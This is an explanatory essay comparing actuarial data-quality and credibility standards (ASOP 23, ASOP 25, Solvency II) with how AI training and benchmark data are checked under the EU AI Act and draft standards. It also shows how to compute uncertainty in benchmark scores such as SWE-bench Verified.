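# Judging whether AI training and evaluation data are fit for purpose, and what actuarial standards offer

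## What actuaries' data rules are and what AI datasets are used for

Actuaries estimate what uncertain future events will cost. Those who practise in the United States work under a professional rule about data, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23: Data Quality* (2016), or ASOP 23. It covers how an actuary chooses data, checks them, relies on data supplied by others and discloses problems with them. AI developers also choose and check data to train and evaluate their models, but no profession binds them to a similar rule.

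In a made-up example, an insurer gives an actuary a file of 40,000 motor claims and asks what next year's policies should cost. The finished work will carry the actuary's name. In 600 rows, the payment date comes before the accident date. Under ASOP 23, the actuary should make a reasonable effort to spot rows like these. If they could change the price significantly, the actuary should consider repairing the data where practical, and should disclose any serious doubts that remain.

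In the other case, an AI laboratory reports that its new model scored 93% on a test of 1,000 questions, but the answer key is wrong for fifty of them. Depending on how the model answered those fifty, its true score could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. The laboratory may have known about the errors or may never have checked. No professional standard specifies who should check the key, how thoroughly, or what to report alongside the score.

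### Actuaries and the people who rely on them

Actuaries price insurance policies, estimate how much money an insurer must hold for claims it has not yet paid, and work out whether a pension fund can pay the pensions it has promised. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that most actuaries work for insurance companies, and that they typically need a bachelor's degree and must pass a series of exams to become certified.

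The actuary's *principal* is the client or employer who asks for the work. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), the Actuarial Standards Board's standard on actuarial communications, defines the *intended users* as the people whom the actuary identifies as able to rely on the findings. In the motor example, the insurer is the principal, and the actuary might name the state regulator who checks the price as an intended user. A journalist who obtains the report is neither a principal nor an intended user. The actuary should take reasonable steps to make the report clear to the journalist, but doesn't owe the journalist an explanation.

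Under ASOP 41, the report should also identify the actuary responsible for it and describe the data and methods clearly enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work is reasonable. A benchmark score on a product page has no stated intended users. Customers, investors, journalists and governments all read it without being told which of them may rely on it or for what purpose.

### Who writes the standards

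The Actuarial Standards Board belongs to the American Academy of Actuaries. It dates from 1988 and has sole authority to write and revise US actuarial standards, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Under the board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013), which introduces all the others, each US actuarial organisation requires its members to satisfy the standards that apply to their work, and a member who breaks one can face the profession's disciplinary process.

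Most of the duties use the word "should", which marks what an actuary would normally do. An actuary with a good reason can do something else and still comply, provided they disclose the departure. "Should consider" is weaker, since the actuary only has to think about the step and may then decide against it. The Board does not prescribe methods, and it accepts that two actuaries can follow the same standard and reach different, reasonable results. So when an actuary has complied with ASOP 23, a reader knows that the actuary thought about the data and disclosed the serious problems they knew of, but the data may still be wrong.

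Li, an actuary who sits on one of the Board's committees, writes in *The Life of an ASOP* that the profession is "largely self-regulated". Actuaries or outsiders can propose a new standard or a change to an old one. A task force may then write a draft, and the Board publishes it for comment, sometimes more than once, before voting to adopt it. One aim Li lists for the standards is to satisfy regulators that actuaries can be trusted, so that legislatures don't need to write the rules themselves. The profession therefore has a selfish reason to keep its standards credible, in addition to serving the public interest.

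### The history and shape of ASOP 23

The Board adopted ASOP 23 in 1993, revised it in 2004 and updated its wording on departures from the standard in 2011. In 2014 it concluded that practice had changed again, as actuaries were putting non-traditional data into predictive models and laws were requiring data submissions. It published a draft in November 2015, received 22 comment letters and adopted the current text in December 2016. This version applies to work for which the actuary received or developed data on or after 30 April 2017.

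The Board described the 2016 changes as clarifications. For instance, it replaced the term "comprehensive" with "sufficient" but kept the definition. It also made explicit that an actuary with poor data may widen the range of estimates without changing the data.

There is no sign of a newer version of ASOP 23. The Actuarial Standards Board's annual report for 2025 covers work on thirteen existing standards, but not ASOP 23. The standard is also absent from the Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* and from its latest news, which is recent enough to include a draft with an October 2026 deadline. However, two standards that ASOP 23 relies on are changing. Comments on a third draft of ASOP 41 closed on 1 June 2026, and the Board has begun to revise ASOP 1.

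ASOP 23 relies mainly on four definitions. Data are *appropriate* if they suit the job the actuary wants them for and have a bearing on whatever the actuary is studying. They are *sufficient* if they contain "enough data elements or records for the analysis", where a data element is one item of information, such as a date of birth. A *review* is "an examination of the obvious characteristics of data" to see whether they look reasonable and consistent for the job. An *audit* is "a formal and systematic examination of data" that tests whether they are accurate and complete. ASOP 23 does not require an audit. The actuary in the motor example should notice payments that come before accidents, but need not check the paper files to find out whether each accident happened.

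From there the standard follows the order of an actual job:

1. In selecting data, the actuary works out what the assignment needs and weighs the candidates, asking whether they are appropriate, current, consistent and sufficient, and whether better data would be worth the trouble of collecting.
2. In reviewing them, the actuary finds out what each data element means and looks for questionable values, or else discloses that there was no review and why.
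3. In using them, the actuary decides whether they are acceptable as they stand, need correction or adjustment, or are so inadequate that the actuary should find other data, do only part of the job or decline it.
4. In relying on data from somebody else, the actuary discloses the reliance, and the supplier keeps responsibility for accuracy and completeness.
5. In disclosing, the actuary gives the sources, whether there was a review, the doubts that remain, the adjustments, and any serious uncertainty or bias that the data may have put into the result.

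Anyone applying ASOP 23 to AI would first have to rewrite its scope, which is too narrow in two ways. The Board counts numerical, census and classification information as data, but excludes "general or qualitative information". Read literally, this means that a huge collection of web pages is not data, although a table of benchmark scores is. The standard also does not apply to the generation of a wholly hypothetical data set, but AI developers now often train models on text that other models wrote.

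Other countries have their own versions. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's *TAS 100* requires members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries to apply effective checks to data, identify the extent of any material bias in them, and include a statement of compliance in any material work. The Council's *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)* page lists version 2.0, in effect since 1 July 2023, as current. The International Actuarial Association has a model standard, ISAP 1, and encourages national bodies to keep their rules substantially consistent with it. The New Zealand Society of Actuaries' *Professional Standard No. 90* is a customised version of ISAP 1. Its definition of data allows for qualitative facts, so it would cover text more easily than the American definition.

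### Training data and evaluation data

AI developers use data for two different purposes. Models learn from *training data*, and people use *evaluation data* to measure what the models have learned.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, they run an enormous quantity of text through the model, much of it from the web, books and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts it slightly after its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any piece of writing but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers use smaller, more deliberately chosen material: written examples of good answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose answers a program can check. A team can read a few thousand post-training examples one by one, but a pre-training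 collection is too large for anyone to read in full, so developers depend on samples and automatic filters to check it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of evaluation data used to compare models. Each item has a task and a way to grade the response. For example, the task might be to work out how many pens a school shop has left if it starts with 7 boxes of 12 and sells 50 pens. The *reference answer*, the one in the benchmark's answer key, is 34. A grading program takes the last number in the model's response and compares it with 34. The model's score is the percentage of items on which its number matches the reference answer.

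Even an item this small can fail in more than one place. The person who wrote the key may have typed 43, and then the program marks every correct response wrong. Or the model may write "thirty-four", and the program may find no number to compare.

Programming benchmarks usually need a different kind of grading, because many different programs can solve the same task correctly. Suppose an item asks for a program that finds the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers. The grader runs the model's program on lists the model has not seen and checks the results. These checks are called *hidden tests*. For the list 3, 1, 2, the program should return 2. For 1, 2, 3, 4, most people would expect 2.5, halfway between the two middle values, but some programmers take the lower of the two and return 2. If the hidden test accepts only 2 and the task description doesn't mention that convention, a program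 that returns 2.5 fails even though it solves the task as written.

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in a model's training data. A contaminated model can give an answer from memory instead of working it out. It could answer 34 without multiplying anything, and if the key wrongly lists 43, it could answer 43 and be marked correct. On the test with fifty wrong answers in its key, a model that got every question right would score 95%. A model that scored 97% would have to match at least twenty of the wrong answers. It might have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or the key might have been in its training data.

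### Why data are good only for a use

Suppose the insurer corrects all 600 dates in the claims file, so that every row is accurate. The file is then probably a sound basis for pricing ordinary motor policies in the area it came from. The same file is useless for pricing house insurance, and doubtful for electric cars if nearly all the claims involve petrol ones. An actuary cannot judge whether data are "appropriate", or even "sufficient", until somebody has specified the job, which is why the ASOP 23 definitions repeatedly refer to "the analysis" and "the assignment". An actuary who only prepares data for other actuaries should likewise apply the relevant parts of the standard as if planning to use the data, with the likely assignment in mind.

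The suitability of an AI dataset also depends on its use, so a single grade of good or bad would hide important differences. A collection of insults from internet forums is poor material for teaching a customer-service assistant how to talk, but useful for training a filter that detects insults. The pen question helps to show whether a small, cheap model can do arithmetic, but it cannot distinguish between two strong models that both get every such question right. Using a benchmark for one purpose can even make it unsuitable for another. Its questions may be excellent practice in mathematics, but a developer who trains a model on them can no longer use them to measure how well that model handles new problems.

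An actuary can judge more easily whether data are fit for purpose, because the principal (the client or employer) provides a specific assignment. A developer who gathers pre-training data often has no purpose that specific, since the finished model may serve lawyers, schoolchildren, programmers and people with uses the company hasn't anticipated. The purpose of evaluation data is easier to define. A laboratory that publishes a benchmark score is making a claim about its model, and anyone can ask whether the benchmark's questions and grading method support that claim.

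## Deciding whether data suit a stated purpose

Under section 3.2 of ASOP 23, an actuary who has a choice of data first considers which data elements the assignment requires and what could replace any that are missing. The actuary then weighs seven factors about the candidate data. The Actuarial Standards Board set no minimum threshold for any of them. It accepts that ideal data may not exist, so the actuary uses data good enough for the analysis and discloses any known significant limitations.

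Two real datasets with made-up assignments show how the list could work for AI. Conceptual 12M (CC12M), from 2021, holds about 12 million images from the web with their alt-text, the short description a website attaches to a picture. A developer wants to use it to pre-train a model that will describe photographs to blind people all over the world. MedQA, a benchmark from the same year, consists of medical exam questions. A hospital group is considering buying an AI assistant to help its doctors with diagnosis, and the seller offers a MedQA score as evidence. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) audits 16 evaluation resources, including both of these datasets.

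### Seven considerations, two datasets

The data should be appropriate, which includes being recent enough. Alt-text is roughly the right material for the developer, since people write it partly for readers who cannot see the image. But some of it is written for search engines or shops, and a blind person learns nothing about the picture from a product code. The age of the collection matters more for pictures of phones than for pictures of mountains, which hardly change. MedQA covers the right subject for the hospital, but its exam questions give the relevant findings in one paragraph, while a doctor has to work out what to ask. If medical advice on a condition has changed since 2021, the answer key may list as correct a treatment that doctors no longer recommend.

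The data should also be internally consistent. In the motor claims file, the actuary looked for payments dated before the accident. In CC12M, the developer could look for copies of one image with contradictory captions, and in MedQA, the hospital could look for near-identical cases with different answers in the key. Units and formats should be checked too. Nayeem and Rafiei found a spelling, date, time or measurement convention that they could classify in 65.85% of MedQA's questions. American forms made up 62.4% of the matches, but only 44.3% when spelling was excluded, so the benchmark mixes conventions. Mixed conventions aren't errors in themselves, but a question that gives a weight in pounds and a dose per kilogram tests arithmetic as well as medicine.

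CC12M looks odd when compared with outside information. Nayeem and Rafiei ran a program that searched the captions for countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. Of the captions it could assign to one country, 10.24% went to Iceland and 9.99% to the United States. Iceland has roughly 400,000 people, about one in 20,000 of the world's population. An actuary who found a similar concentration in claims data would want to know why. Tourists may photograph Iceland a lot, a few websites may reuse the same captions, or the program may have misread something. The program did not analyze the pictures, so the count alone cannot show which explanation is right. Under ASOP 23, the actuary need only consider outside information that is relevant, readily available and already known to them, and a population figure would surely qualify. The hospital could similarly compare the patients in MedQA's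 questions with the patients in its own wards.

Under ASOP 23, sufficiency is a matter of degree. Twelve million captioned images may be plenty for teaching a model what a dog looks like but include very few street scenes from Malawi. Similarly, MedQA may have plenty of questions overall but too few about children if the hospital mostly treats them. Deciding how many records or questions are enough is partly a statistical problem, which the next section covers.

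The actuary must also weigh significant limitations in the data, but only known ones. Under such a rule, a developer who had never counted the countries in CC12M would not have had to consider that Iceland was overrepresented until Nayeem and Rafiei published their figures in October 2026. This gives people some reason not to look for limitations, and the separate duty to review data only partly offsets it.

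Then the actuary asks whether other data would be better, and whether they would be worth the trouble of collecting. For CC12M, captions in other languages are an obvious candidate. In a collection of Wikipedia images, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the US share fell from 20.0% for English text to 8.5% for a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. But the world's ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of that sample. Adding those languages would probably do little for a user in Malawi, and the developer might have to pay people there for photographs and descriptions. The hospital's best alternative is its own past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Doctors would have to select and check them, and the records are confidential, but a few hundred cases seem worth the trouble for a purchase that could affect thousands of patients.

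Sampling comes last on the list. CC12M contains only pictures that somebody put online with a description, so it is not a random sample of the world's photographs. Across the five image collections in the audit, a country's share of the captions closely followed its share of world GDP, with an average correlation of 0.78. (Nayeem and Rafiei excluded countries with fewer than a million people, including Iceland, from that calculation.) MedQA's questions come from exam writers, who sensibly choose questions that separate competent candidates from the rest. A score on such questions is a poor estimate of how often an assistant will be right on an ordinary ward.

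### The legal tests for insurers and AI providers

European insurance law turns similar considerations into conditions that data must meet. Solvency II is the EU's regime for making sure insurers can pay claims. Article 82 of its directive, *Data quality and application of approximations, including case-by-case approaches, for technical provisions*, requires insurers to have procedures that ensure "the appropriateness, completeness and accuracy of the data" behind their technical provisions, the money they set aside for future claims. *Data used in the calculation of technical provisions*, a May 2021 page from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, sets out how a more detailed regulation defines these three words. Data count as complete, accurate or appropriate only if they meet every condition listed under that word. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)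 .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) has since revised parts of the rules on technical provisions, so an insurer should check the wording against the amended text.

The EU AI Act sets its own data requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The requirements apply to training data, testing data, and validation data, which developers use to tune a system before the final test. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

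| Requirement | Solvency II, Article 19 | AI Act, Article 10(3) and (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the purpose | "consistent with the purposes for which they will be used" | "relevant, sufficiently representative", judged "in view of the intended purpose" |
| Completeness | "sufficient historical information to assess the characteristics of the underlying risks"; no relevant data left out "without justification" | "complete", but only "to the best extent possible" |
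| Accuracy | "free from material errors" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |
| Statistical quality | no "material estimation error" | "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used |
| Fit with the setting | "appropriately reflect the risks" that the insurer faces | account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" |

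The two laws treat errors differently. Under Solvency II, an estimation error is material if it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the result, including supervisors. By that standard, the fifty wrong answers in the key to the 1,000-question test would be material, because they could easily reverse the order of two models that scored 93% and 95%. Article 10 has no such threshold. Read literally, it makes the outcome depend on how far the provider could have removed the errors. A company might therefore fail over errors that changed nobody's decision if it could have checked the key with little effort, or pass despite errors that did change decisions if it had no way to correct them. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10 makes the law sound stricter than it is, because it describes the data simply as "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

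Solvency II is also stricter than ASOP 23 about why good data are lacking. Insurers with too little good data may use approximations, but EIOPA's *Appropriate use of approximations to calculate the best estimate* excludes cases where the shortage comes from the insurer's own inadequate procedures for collecting, storing or validating data. ASOP 23 has no equivalent condition for an actuary who decides to go ahead with poor data.

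Article 10(2) also requires providers to manage, among other things, the origin of the data, possible biases, and the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the datasets they need. It goes further than the ASOP 23 list by requiring providers to attend to their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the hospital, that would mean writing down why exam answers should predict good diagnoses.

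These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already governs. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

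### Standards for dataset quality

According to the Omnibus, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only after confirming that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, 2026). So the duties will start even if the standard explaining how to meet them is unfinished.

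The main standard for Article 10 is prEN 18284, a draft on the quality and governance of datasets. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it, and providers could use the finished version to show that they comply with the law. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the standard will define ways to measure "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". It will cover training, validation and test data for any AI technology. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined a June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. That version included a part on the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that test questions should not just reword the training material.

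In February 2026, the drafters were aiming to send the text to the Commission by 15 June, before opening it to public comment. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development in July (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). It could move quickly from there, because under the fast-track procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well and leave any comments for the next version. A related draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 after drawing 1,288 comments, but was on Luxembourg's list of published standards by July.

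When a standard is fast-tracked, the law's requirements may take effect before anyone deals with commenters' objections. Confidentiality rules also cover unfinished drafts. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how organisations develop these standards.

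Developers can already buy the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Its first four parts came out in 2024, a fifth on governance in February 2025 and a sixth on visualising data quality in 2026. Part 2 provides a data quality model and measures, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) records the start of its adoption as a European standard. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". An organisation could therefore follow Part 3 and still choose MedQA for a job it doesn't suit.

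### From a benchmark score to a claim about real use

Suppose the seller reports that its assistant scored 90% on MedQA. The hospital wants to know whether the assistant will help its doctors, and can judge that from the score only if several conditions hold.

The grading has to recognise correct answers. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this on DROP, a reading benchmark whose grading program compares a response with a reference text. They took correct answers and changed the spelling, date format or time format without changing the meaning. The score fell from 100% to 33.3% under exact matching, and to 77.2% under a measure that gives partial credit. The size of the first drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36 to 92 points. The experiment shows that a correct answer can lose marks because its format is more common in Britain than in America, but it doesn't show how often models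 write answers in these other forms.

Next, the result has to hold for similar questions the model hasn't seen, which depends on the number of questions and on whether any were in the training data. Finally, assistants that do better on exam questions also have to do better with patients. The hospital could test that directly by running several assistants on its own past cases. If those with higher MedQA scores also diagnose more of the cases correctly, the benchmark is a useful shortcut. If the order is different, a MedQA score of 90% is little help in choosing which assistant to buy.

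Benchmark documentation gives a buyer little help with this last step. Nayeem and Rafiei distinguish *source users*, whose writing and judgements went into a dataset, from *target users*, whose needs its results are meant to inform. Two annotators scored the public documentation for all 16 resources from 0 to 2 on six criteria. A score of 1 meant that the documentation mentioned the matter, while a 2 required something a reader could inspect, such as a metadata field or an evaluation rule. All 16 resources scored 2 for source users and 1 for target users. Each mentions who or what its results are for, but none ties its scores to those people or settings in a way that others can check. Nine give some information about the people who supplied labels or answers, and only four mention conventions such as date formats.

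Nayeem and Rafiei wrote the criteria themselves and did not pick the resources at random. Five of the 16 are image collections like CC12M, which developers use for training, and a training collection may reasonably have no particular target users. Missing documentation also doesn't prove that a score fails to predict real performance. Still, the result was the same for all 11 text benchmarks, which include some of the best known in the field. A hospital that read MedQA's documentation would learn that the questions came from medical exams, but would find no evidence that scores predict performance on its wards. A seller who offers the score would have to supply that evidence.

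### Models without a single purpose

ASOP 23 and Article 10 both start from an intended purpose. A general-purpose model doesn't have one, so it might seem that nobody can judge whether its data are appropriate.

The best approach is to judge the data separately for each claim made about the model. If a developer claims that the model can diagnose as well as a junior doctor, the evaluation data have to support that claim. If the developer claims that it works well in Swahili, outsiders can ask how much Swahili text was in the training data, and whether Swahili speakers wrote the test questions or a program translated them from English. Similarly, when data cannot support a whole assignment, actuaries may, with the principal's consent, complete only the parts for which the data are suitable.

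This reply works better for evaluation data than for training data, because training data affect everything the model does, including uses nobody has made claims about. A developer could also avoid scrutiny by claiming less, since "a helpful assistant" is too vague to need any particular evidence. The rule would therefore have to cover customers too, so that anyone who puts a model to a specific use is treated as claiming that it suits that use and has to support the claim. Article 10 partly works this way, because it applies to a high-risk system with an intended purpose, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. But the company selling that tool may have built it on another company's model and never seen the training data, so it cannot judge most of the data behind the tool, even though it can test how the tool ranks applicants.

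### Text and synthetic data

A further obstacle is that the ASOP 23 definition of data leaves out web pages. The definition covers numerical, census or classification information and anything derived mathematically from it. A web page isn't that kind of information, so the numbers that language models convert its text into don't fit the definition either. However, a developer's records of each page's language, date and source do fit.

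The standard also covers some text. Actuaries regularly work with insurance contracts and pension plan documents, which ASOP 23 treats as "other information relevant to the use of data". They may rely on such documents supplied by others unless it becomes apparent that the documents are unsuitable. This duty is lighter than the one for data, and would be too light for the main material a model learns from.

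A wider definition of data would formally close the gap, and the draft standard prEN 18284 already covers any data. Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A payment dated before its accident needs an explanation whatever the claims file is for, but a web page arguing that the earth is flat may be what a developer needs to train a filter for conspiracy theories.

*Synthetic data* are generated by a program rather than recorded from the world. ASOP 23 exempts the generation of wholly hypothetical data, which makes sense when an actuary invents a claims file to test software, because the file isn't supposed to describe real claims. But a developer who trains a medical model on invented patients expects the model to learn something about real ones.

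However, the exemption covers only generating the data, so there is a good argument that an actuary who later selects or uses them for an analysis still has to follow the standard. The data must also be *wholly* hypothetical, which seems to exclude a set of real exam questions with model-written answers. EU law doesn't rule out synthetic data either. Under the Omnibus, providers may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not serve that purpose.

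A workable rule for invented data would start with their intended use. If a program can check every answer in a set of invented arithmetic problems, it hardly matters that the events they describe never happened. Invented patient notes need more care. The developer should know which model wrote them, what instructions it was given, and what anyone removed afterwards. Solvency II already requires insurers to know the origin of external data and the methods used to process them. Checks for internal consistency will probably be less useful than usual, because language models are good at writing consistent text. Ten thousand invented notes could contain no contradictions and still include far too few elderly patients with three illnesses at once, and the developer would find that out only by comparing them with real records.

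## Deciding whether there is enough data

Suppose that 270 of the 40,000 claims in the motor insurer's file involve electric cars. The insurer covered 3,000 electric cars for a year, so it received 9 claims per 100 cars, compared with 7 across the industry. The actuary pricing electric cars for next year could use the insurer's 9, the industry's 7, or something in between. *Credibility theory* is the set of methods actuaries use to decide how much weight to give a body of data.

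The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), or ASOP 25, is the profession's rule on credibility, which it defines as the "predictive value in a given application" that the actuary attaches to a set of data. ASOP 25 applies whenever an actuary blends data from different sources or describes data as statistically credible. The standard traces credibility theory to a 1914 paper, and its appendix describes several formulas, including the two below.

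### How actuaries weigh a small body of data

The classical method starts with the number of claims that would make the insurer's own figure reliable enough to use alone. If accidents happen independently, the yearly number of claims varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. With n expected claims, the typical chance error is therefore √n/n, or 1/√n, as a share of the total. That is 10% for 100 claims and 1% for 10,000. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. An actuary who wants a 90% probability of being within 5% of the true claim frequency therefore needs 1.645/√n to be no more than 0.05, which gives

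n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

At this level the insurer's own data have *full credibility*. The two percentages are conventions, and under ASOP 25 the actuary chooses them. If an error of 10% is acceptable, the requirement falls to 271 claims, which the electric cars nearly meet. The calculation covers only the number of claims. Claim sizes also vary, so an actuary usually needs more claims to estimate the total cost.

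Below the full standard, the actuary gives the insurer's figure a weight Z between 0 and 1, and gives the outside figure the rest:

estimate = Z × own figure + (1 − Z) × outside figure.

Multiplying the insurer's figure by Z shrinks its chance error by the same factor. The actuary chooses the Z that reduces the error to the permitted 5%, so Z × 1.645/√n = 0.05, which gives Z = √(n/1,082). For 270 claims, Z is about 0.5, so the estimate is halfway between 9 and 7, or 8 claims per 100 cars.

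This rule ignores the quality of the outside data. The industry figure gets half the weight whether other insurers' customers are much like this insurer's or nothing like them. The Bühlmann formula deals with that:

Z = n/(n + K).

Here n is the amount of the insurer's own data, counted in insured cars. K is the chance variance in one car's results divided by the variance in true claim frequency between insurers. When n equals K, the insurer's own figure gets half the weight. At around 7 claims per 100 cars, the chance variance is about 0.07 per car. If true frequencies differ between insurers with a standard deviation of 1 claim per 100 cars, the variance between them is 0.0001 and K is 700. With 3,000 cars, Z is then 0.81 and the estimate is 8.6 claims per 100 cars. If insurers differ less, with a standard deviation of 0.2 claims per 100 cars, K rises to 17,500, Z falls to 0.15 and the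 estimate is 7.3.

The hospital considering an AI assistant could use the same formula. Suppose the assistant diagnoses 72% of 150 past cases correctly, while it averaged 80% at other hospitals that tested it, and its true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. K is then about 0.16/0.05², or 64, Z is 0.70, and the best estimate for this hospital is about 74%. The estimate should exclude the seller's 90% on MedQA. Under ASOP 25, outside data should have characteristics similar to those of the actuary's own data, and an actuary who cannot adjust dissimilar data to fit should not use them.

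### The standard error of a benchmark score

A benchmark score also depends on chance, because other questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

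√(p(1 − p)/n).

The score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate on the whole pool about 95% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in a software project, and uses hidden tests to check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* attributes the higher score to Claude Opus 4.5. The standard error of that score is √(0.809 × 0.191/500), or about 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 77% to 84%. The lower score has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points, which makes the six-point rise about 2.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap that large about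 2% of the time.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, though, because both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind says anything about which model is better. A *paired comparison* uses only the tasks where the results differ. If the new model solves b tasks that the old one failed, and fails c tasks that the old one solved, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

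√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Suppose the new model solved 45 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 15 that the old one solved. The net gain is 30 tasks, or six points. The standard error is now 1.5 points, so the rise is almost four standard errors. If the counts were 75 and 45, the net gain would be the same, but the rise would be 2.8 standard errors. The two headline scores are the same in both cases, so a reader can make this calculation only if the developers publish results task by task.

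Grouped questions need a correction in the other direction. If one hailstorm damages 300 insured cars, the insurer has 300 claims but has learned about only one storm. Many reading benchmarks similarly include several questions about each passage, and a model that misinterprets a passage may get all of them wrong. For each group, Miller's correction adds up the differences between the question scores and the overall average. It then squares these sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of questions. The correction raised the standard error on the reading benchmark DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP has more than 9,000 questions, but they give about as much precision as a thousand independent ones.

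Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running each question several times reduces the error from this variation, but not the error from the choice of questions. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks with five runs per task, rerunning the models hardly changed the scores, and most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were included.

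Whether that uncertainty matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, on the wider universe of similar questions. A developer who claims only that a model solved these 500 tasks can ignore how they were chosen. Anyone who concludes that the model is better at programming is making a claim about generalized accuracy and needs the wider margin of error. NIST recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. These statistical models are uncommon in AI evaluation, but ASOP 25 already described them as emerging actuarial practice in 2013.

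### How many questions are enough

An evaluator can turn these formulas around and work out how many questions a comparison needs. Miller's version for two models that answer each question once is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²,

where v is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a single question and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real gap of size d. With v at 1/9, an invented but plausible value, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That this is close to the actuaries' 1,082 is a coincidence, since the two numbers answer different questions.

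The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified are much closer together than three points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published results for the top thirty entries. Neighbours in the ranking typically had different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, which puts v at about 0.12. At that value, detecting a one-point gap would take around 9,600 tasks. Paired tests on the existing 500 found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighbours. The neighbours may still differ in quality, but the benchmark can't rank them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used a stricter test that accounts for the many comparisons in a leaderboard. The test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.4 points.

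The same 500 tasks used to be enough to distinguish among the leading models. In September 2024, the top ten models' scores spanned 19.2 points, and Dong and colleagues could divide the models into three distinct groups. Two years later, the scores spanned 3.6 points and there was only one group. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and that none of them solved another 51, which leaves 164 tasks that can distinguish between them. In ASOP 23's terms, the tasks may still be sufficient for showing that a new model is far behind the leaders, but not for choosing between the first and the second.

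Under ASOP 23, sufficiency can depend on data elements as well as records, and evaluators can likewise collect more information about each task. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests. When Dong and colleagues marked each result as a pass or a fail against the median human contestant, they couldn't separate the top ten models. With a graded score that gave extra credit for beating that human, the same 40 contests separated the models into at least two groups, and probably three. Recording how well a program performed often takes much less work than writing thousands of new tasks, but it doesn't help where a task has only one correct result.

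### What guidance asks for and what developers report

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of a voluntary guide for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyse and report results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, a network of AI evaluation bodies from nine countries and the EU, followed in July with guidance for outside evaluators. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it asks them to report standard errors or intervals with their results and, where possible, to choose the number of questions with a power analysis, such as Miller's formula.

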